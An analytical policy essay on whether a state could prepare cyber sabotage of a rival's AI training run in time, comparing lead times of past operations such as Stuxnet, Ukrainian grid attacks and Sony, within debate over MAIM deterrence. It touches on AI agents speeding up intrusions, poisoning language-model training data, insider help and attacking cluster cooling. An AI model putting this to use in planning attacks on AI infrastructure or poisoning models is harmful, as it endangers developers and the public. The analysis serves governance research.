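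The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited old weaknesses and did only what ordinary hackers could have done, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before.

After an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated AI tools. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham then called this confirmed, but his office did not go that far. Nobody has published forensic findings or a date of entry. Burnham was also describing what happened after the attack became apparent, and the speed of the final stage is weak evidence of how long the preparation took. An attack can also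 be fast without AI, as NotPetya was when it spread across a continent within hours in 2017.

CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote a function in the wiper used against the manufacturer in the Polish attacks, because the function's style differs from the rest of the program and its comments make no sense. The function overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but it ran significantly slower than overwriting whole files would have. Newer models would probably do better.

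### The stages AI could shorten

The case that AI could greatly shorten lead times is strongest for breaking into a network and spreading through it. People do this work slowly, partly because they have other things to do. CERT Polska reports attacker activity at the smaller plant on only a handful of the 11 days, and over the same period the attackers were also preparing to hit more than 30 other sites. AI agents could have worked on every site at once and through the night. If the steps took only hours, as the simulations suggest, the attackers might have needed two or three days instead of 11.

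AI might also shorten the time attackers need to learn how a victim's systems work. In Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Most of the operations since Stuxnet took so long because the attackers had to learn the victim's systems, so an AI that learns quickly would remove a bigger obstacle than one that only enters commands quickly.

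AI will probably save less time in writing code, because attackers can already produce a simple wiper quickly. Time stamps in the wipers from the large Polish plant suggest that the attackers finished the first version three days before the attack and, after it failed, built two more within an hour of each other the same afternoon. Time stamps are easy to forge, but these fit the other evidence. AI could help more with malware like Industroyer, which requires knowledge of specialised equipment.

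Sceptics point out that much of the delay is deliberate. During the early activity at the large plant, the intruders spread out their work, mostly kept to business hours, and moved between computers the way staff did. An AI agent that tried thousands of things overnight would have finished sooner but would have been much easier to notice. The simulations leave out this greater risk of detection.

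An attacker who needs only a few hours does not have to look normal for months. AISI says that an attacker would have to avoid or "outpace" the people defending a network, and outpacing them is easiest when few of them are at work. The Polish attackers scanned the smaller plant on a Sunday and connected to its controllers on Christmas Day. A five-hour attack could be over before anybody had read the first alert. This would be much riskier against a company with a security team on duty at all hours, which a leading AI developer ought to have.

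Testing may stay slow for physical targets, because AI does not change how long a centrifuge takes to break. Attackers also need a copy of the target to rehearse on. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, a small network with no machinery attached. A state could use a rougher copy, and could build it with AI, but it would first have to find out how the target is set up.

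AI does not speed up a government's approval of an attack. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people kept control of the important decisions, and a state has more reason to do so when a mistake could start a war. A government could save time by giving its AI agents permission in advance, but it would then have less control over what they hit. Maschmeyer's trilemma predicts this trade-off between speed and control.

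How much time AI saves depends on how much of an operation is hands-on work. Suppose a 60-day operation consists of 20 days of hands-on work and 40 days of hiding, testing and waiting for approval. An AI that did the hands-on work ten times faster would cut those 20 days to two and the total to 42. If hands-on work filled 50 of the 60 days, the same AI would cut the total to 15. Nobody knows which split is closer to the truth. In Lviv, for instance, 218 of the 280 days could have been either work or waiting.

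Defenders can use the same AI models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers do, and the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with them within hours instead of days. If many follow that advice, stockpiled flaws and old footholds will become useless sooner. States would then have less use for access gained years in advance and more reason to want attacks they can prepare quickly.

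## Whether a state could prepare sabotage within one training run

Past operations are still the best evidence of how long preparation takes, though AI tools may shorten future ones. The table below compares the main past operations, leaving out attacks that disrupted nothing, such as Industroyer2. The last column shows whether the access lead time is shorter than the reference runs of 90 and 260 days. A dash means the attackers did not need to enter a separate control system.

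| Operation | Access lead time | Campaign lead time | Control lead time | Length of effect | Precise? | Confidence in dates | Run it fits within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games, losses of 2009–10 | 2 to 3 years | 3 to 4 years | At least 2 weeks | 6 months to 2 years of delay, disputed | No | Low | Neither |
| Shamoon, 2012 | Unknown | Unknown | — | About 10 days | Unproven | Low | Unclear |
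| Ukraine's election commission, 2014 | About 2 months at most | 67 to 88 days | — | Up to 20 hours | Doubtful | Medium | Both |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | 60 days | 83 days | — | No firm figure | Fairly | High | Both |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | About 270 days (183 to 590) | Up to 590 days | Under 7 months | 6 hours | Yes | Medium | Probably neither |
| Ukraine's treasury, 2016 | 36 to 66 days | Unknown | — | No firm figure | Plausibly | Medium | Both |
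| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | Probably 231 to 260 days (47 to 333) | 360 to 950 days | 16 days | 75 minutes | No | High for control, low for the rest | Probably the long run |
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than 74 days | 178 to 208 days | — | Up to a month for some victims | No | Medium | Long run, perhaps the short one |
| Triton, 2017 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No firm figure | No | Low | Unclear |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | Unknown | About 12 months, disputed | — | No firm figure | No | Low | Unclear |
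| Viasat, 2022 | Unknown | Over a year, unconfirmed | About 12 hours | Until customers replaced their modems | No | Low | Unclear |
| Ukrtelecom, 2022 | At most 32 days, barring older access | About a month | — | 15 to 24 hours | Unproven | Low | Both |
| Prestige ransomware, 2022 | About 140 days | Unknown | — | No firm figure | Unproven | Medium | Long run |
| Ukrainian grid, October 2022 | 102 to 131 days | Unknown | Up to 3 months | Unknown | Unproven | Medium | Long run |
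| Kyivstar, 2023 | Months | Unknown | — | Days | Unproven | Low | Unclear |
| Heating in Lviv, 2024 | 280 days | Unknown | Unknown | Almost 2 days | Probably | Medium | Neither |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | At least 21 days | Unknown | Unknown | No firm figure | Unproven | Low | Unclear |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | 11 days | Longer, but unknown | 11 days | No firm figure | Doubtful | Medium | Both |

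Five operations fit inside the short training run. In four of them, the attackers targeted ordinary computer or telecoms networks. In the fifth, they stopped a turbine at the Polish plant, but they probably hadn't chosen the plant in advance. Attackers who disrupted physical equipment they had chosen beforehand generally spent more than 100 days in the victim's network. Past operations therefore give a state much less reason to expect that it could damage particular machines in the time available.

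The effects of the quick operations also tended to be brief, though Sony presumably took longer than the others to recover because thousands of its computers were wiped. Most of the longest disruptions came from operations that took years, like Olympic Games, or that hit thousands of bystanders, like NotPetya and the Viasat attack.

### How much of a run is left for preparation

A government that reacts to a training run can't start preparing on the run's first day. It has to learn that the run is happening and decide to sabotage it, and the attack has to come early enough to matter. The time available for preparation is

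T = L − n − d − r

where L is the length of the run, n is the number of days until the rival learns of it, d is the number of days the rival takes to decide, and r is the number of days that must remain when the attack takes effect.

Suppose a run lasts 100 days, as Gemini 1.0 Ultra's did. If the rival learns of it after 30 days, takes 14 days to decide and has to strike at least seven days before the end, it has 49 days to prepare. The 30, 14 and seven days are guesses.

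The attack on Ukrtelecom would fit into 49 days. The attack on the election commission took too long, at 67 days from the first reconnaissance, and so did the grid attack of October 2022, at 102 days or more from the first trace of the hackers. The attack on Sony would have overrun the 49 days by almost five weeks.

One training run would easily be long enough for the last 16 days of the 2016 grid attack, counted from the hackers' activity in the control network, or for the 17 days between the date on the 2022 script and the outage. But in both cases the hackers were already inside the victim's network when that period began.

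A 180-day run, the length of Falcon-180B's, leaves 129 days after the same deductions. That is more than two and a half times what the shorter run leaves, although the run itself is 1.8 times as long. The next table adds the two reference runs.

| Length of run (days) | Time available (days) | Operations that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 39 | Ukrtelecom, the smaller Polish plant, perhaps the treasury |
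| 100 | 49 | The same |
| 180 | 129 | Also Sony, the election commission and probably the grid attack of October 2022 |
| 260 | 209 | Also Prestige and NotPetya, perhaps the grid attacks of 2015 and 2016 |

The 30 days for detection could be far too low. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 with its model R1, which needed much less computing infrastructure than American models. A government that learns of a model only when the developer releases it has no time to prepare. Arnold also warns of false alarms. A country that stockpiles chips may only be planning an ordinary cloud computing service, and ruling that out also takes time.

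The 30-day figure could also be too high, because developers sometimes announce their plans, as Amodei did for Anthropic's next pre-training run. If a rival learned of a 100-day run 30 days before it started, n would be −30 and the rival would have 109 days to prepare, enough for an operation like the one against Sony.

A government may need more than two weeks to make a decision that could start a war. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by the policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney, notes that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with a nuclear strike. But a government can let its hackers prepare while it debates. The 14 days then no longer need to be subtracted, which leaves 63 days for preparation. That would cover the 60 days that Sony's attackers spent inside the network, but not also the three weeks of research and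 phishing before they got in.

A strike seven days before the end of the run is probably too late for many purposes, because a model that has finished 93 per cent of its training may already have most of the abilities that worried the rival. If the strike must come before the run is 60 per cent complete, r rises to 40 and the rival has only 16 days to prepare.

### How an AI cluster differs from past targets

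None of the operations in the table hit an AI training cluster, so a state trying to disrupt a training run would have no public example to learn from. Maschmeyer expects that hackers who need to act fast will often be unable to attack the most sensitive targets, because these require so much reconnaissance and development. A first attack on a cluster would therefore probably take longer than a comparable attack on a familiar target.

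Checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that developers save during a run, also limit the delay a saboteur can cause. If an attack stops the run but leaves the checkpoints intact, the delay is the time needed for repairs plus the training time since the last usable checkpoint. If a developer saves a checkpoint every six hours and needs two days for repairs, each attack delays the run by at most two and a quarter days. The saboteur would have to succeed at least 19 times to cause a six-week delay.

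*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question. Russian hackers sometimes managed it in wartime Ukraine. But a company that has just lost two days of an expensive training run has a strong reason to find out how the attackers got in, so each new attempt would probably take longer to prepare.

A saboteur could instead try to secretly corrupt the training without stopping it, as Stuxnet did with enrichment. The developer would then lose all the training done since the corruption began. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that gives its author's view and not the whole institute's, expresses doubt that this would work well. Developers track a model's performance meticulously during pre-training, so they could plausibly notice the interference long before training ended and return to an earlier checkpoint.

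Secret corruption also has to start early. To waste six weeks of training, it would have to go unnoticed for about six weeks, which raises r to 42. In the 100-day example, the saboteur would have only 14 days to prepare this kind of sabotage, which took years at Natanz.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the developer could also move training to another facility or rebuild the one it lost. MIRI adds that the hardware may be of different makes and belong to different operators, and that someone could stop a spreading attack by turning off the power. It estimates that even Stuxnet affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

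But sabotaging more sites would not necessarily take much more preparation. Shared equipment and passwords let attackers hit many Polish wind and solar farms on the same day. A company that runs the same management software at all its data centres might leave them open to a similar attack. If each site has a different operator, the saboteur would have to study each one separately, as the hackers did with the three Ukrainian electricity companies in 2015.

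A developer's precautions might do more damage than the attack itself. Aramco, Sony and Ukrtelecom added to their disruption by disconnecting machines or customers to contain an attack. An AI developer that can't tell what intruders changed may have to check its code, training data and checkpoints before it can trust them. These checks could take much longer than restarting the servers, and may be the most realistic way for a short outage to become a delay of weeks. But no public case shows how long they would take for a frontier model.

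A longer delay might be hard to cause. The forum post *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models military strikes and finds that destroying between 50 and 90 per cent of a country's present AI computing capacity would do little to slow its progress towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because so much new capacity is on the way. A government could also give the surviving chips to its leading developer. A wiper that leaves the chips undamaged is therefore unlikely to hold a country back for years. The model measures progress over several years, however, so it does not rule out the loss of a single training run.

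### Why it might be easier

Some features of a cluster would save attackers time. Much of the software around it is similar to what other large companies use, so experienced hackers would already know how to steal passwords and move between machines. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that governments have mostly treated AI data centres as ordinary data centres, with no separate cybersecurity requirements.

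Attackers could also practise on real equipment. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, a standard cabinet holds four AI servers with 32 graphics processors in total. A state that could obtain a few cabinets would find rehearsal much easier than the saboteurs of Natanz did. A few cabinets might be enough to test a wiper, though they would not behave like a whole cluster.

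A cluster also depends heavily on power and cooling. Researchers cited by Help Net Security estimate that Project Rainier, an Indiana site built for Anthropic and Amazon, draws 751 megawatts. That is more than three times the load cut off by the 2016 attack near Kyiv. They also note that racks drawing more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, so an attacker who stopped the cooling could probably force the operator to shut those racks down. Russian hackers have years of practice with electricity systems, and some of that experience would be useful here.

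But attacks on specific physical equipment took the longest to prepare of any group in the table, and a power cut alone would leave the checkpoints intact. To delay the run by weeks, the attackers would have to damage equipment that is slow to replace. For that, they would need to learn how the site's protective systems work, which the hackers near Kyiv may have failed to do.

An insider could make preparation much faster. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that someone with authorised access could damage equipment at an AI data centre or help prepare a later cyber attack. Recruiting such a person may take years, but the sites have fixed, known addresses, so a state could start long before it knew of a particular training run.

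A state could also poison the training data well in advance. Research cited by Help Net Security found that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a large language model stays nearly constant however big the training set is. A state could therefore plant enough of them with little effort, perhaps before the developer had scheduled the run. But it could not be sure which model would learn from them, and a developer that never noticed the problem would finish its run on time, so poisoning is better suited to making a model unreliable than to delaying it.

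A state in a hurry might not use hackers. Good Authority's *Putin's invasion of Ukraine didn't rely on cyberwarfare. Here's why* argues that Russia could shell a Ukrainian substation far more easily than hack it. Data centres are also vulnerable to physical attack. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing regional outages. But the victim of such an attack knows who did it, so a government that wants to avoid a war would still have reason to prefer a slower, secret method.

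### The dispute over MAIM's timing

MAIM depends on rivals being able to disrupt an AI project before it succeeds. Arnold quotes the original proposal as relying on the "relative ease" of cyber espionage and sabotage. The proposal's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, later defended that view with Khoja in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They say that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that fixing it would take time and effort the companies need to compete with one another.

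Their most important argument about timing is that military cyber commands need little justification to develop attacks on AI data centres, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is the commands' job even when little is at stake. If so, much of the work would be complete before anyone detected a dangerous run, and the lead times in the table would matter less than the time from order to effect.

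This is plausible, but a cyber command with orders to prepare is not necessarily ready, and Hendrycks and Khoja don't estimate how long the preparation takes or how long it stays useful. If Black is right, Russia's hackers ran short of access soon after the invasion of Ukraine, despite nearly a year of preparation.

On timing, the critics mainly argue that a rival may not know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a developer could hide a project, perhaps in an underground data centre, and that outsiders may be unable to judge how capable a visible project is. They also say that AI lacks an unmistakable event like a missile launch. Because progress is gradual, a government can always find a reason to wait another week. In the calculation above, this hesitation adds to n and d, so even a well-prepared state could run out of time.

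Supporters of MAIM propose a red line at an intelligence recursion, the point at which AI systems carry out AI research without people. MIRI objects that a recursion might move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond, and that it would be about the last possible moment to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they say leaves "plenty of time to disrupt".

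Whether they are right depends on how many months the recursion lasts. After the illustrative deductions, a 90-day recursion would leave a rival 39 days, too few for most of the operations in the table. A year-long one would leave 314 days, enough for nearly all of them. Arnold also considers a breakthrough that takes "minutes, hours, or days". Only a state with access, tools and permission already in place could respond to that, and it might still fail to notice in time.

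MIRI's objection is therefore strong against a state that waits for the recursion before preparing, but much weaker against one that has been inside the developer's network for a year. MIRI could still rely on its other argument, that sabotage only delays a project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might press on, but say MAIM would still be useful if it made the rival spend more on defence and choose less risky methods. That makes the length of the delay less important, but the saboteur still has to be ready in time.

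Theft would be quicker to prepare than disruption. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing a model arguably counts as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the rivals. Thieves have to reach the model and get a copy out, but they do not have to learn how to break anything or strike on a particular day. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A state that only wants to keep up might therefore never need to attempt disruption, which is harder.

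Preparation time will also depend on developers' security measures. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to secret sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone.

If MAIM depends on lax security, it may work best the first time a state uses it, because developers may tighten their security after an attack. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* says that cyber attacks on critical infrastructure can mostly be used only once, because each attack reveals a flaw that the victim can repair. The post suggests that after a few prominent incidents the largest companies might disconnect their most sensitive clusters from the internet and screen staff more carefully. Later saboteurs would then have to get across an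 air gap, as the saboteurs at Natanz did.

### Preparing before the run begins

A state would probably start preparing before the training run began. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a useful comparison because the government chose the date but told very few people. The security researcher Marina Krotofil told Tech Monitor that Russia needed to start preparing a year ahead to use cyber attacks effectively. She suggested that it did not do so because President Putin gave his inner circle only about two months' notice. But Black thinks the hackers had almost a year to prepare.

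They could both be right if the hackers had general orders to collect access but didn't know exactly what it was for. On the day of the invasion, they would then have had access to many networks but few attacks designed for the army's needs. A state that broke into AI companies before it knew which run it wanted to stop would be in a similar position.

Some of that early work would last from one run to the next. Employees keep their accounts, and a company is unlikely to reorganise its whole network whenever it trains a new model. There are also few enough targets for a state to study them all. Research described by Help Net Security covers just 11 frontier data centres in the United States and China.

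Other work would have to wait. If the developer moves to a new cluster with different hardware and perhaps a different operator, the saboteurs can't learn how it works until it is built. Sandworm spent 16 days in the control network in 2016, which is a rough guide to how quickly a team that already has tools and office access can finish an attack. At that pace, the saboteurs would have 33 of the 49 days in the first example to spare. But Sandworm made mistakes that a longer test might have caught, so a state that cared about precision would be wise to use some of the spare time for testing.

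### When training does not stop

A single run may also be the wrong period to compare preparation time with. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that training used to dominate spending on computing, but running finished models and continuing research now seem to take a growing share. If a company trains or improves models all year, a saboteur who misses one run can attack the next.

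Suppose a developer trains models back to back, each for 90 days. A state that starts from nothing and needs 270 days to prepare would miss the first three runs but be ready as the fourth begins. The delay would be a serious problem only if one of those three runs produced something decisive. A state that only wants to slow a rival down has no such deadline. MIRI's essay reports that in a limited sample of war games in which the United States and China sabotage each other, both usually keep making progress, but more slowly.

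Continuous development could also make it harder for a state to know when to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that large pre-training runs might be relatively easy to sabotage, but that other countries might get little warning if a small amount of further training on an existing model were enough to produce dangerous abilities. That further training might last much less than 90 days, so a state that had years to get into the developer's network might have only days to realise that it needed to act.
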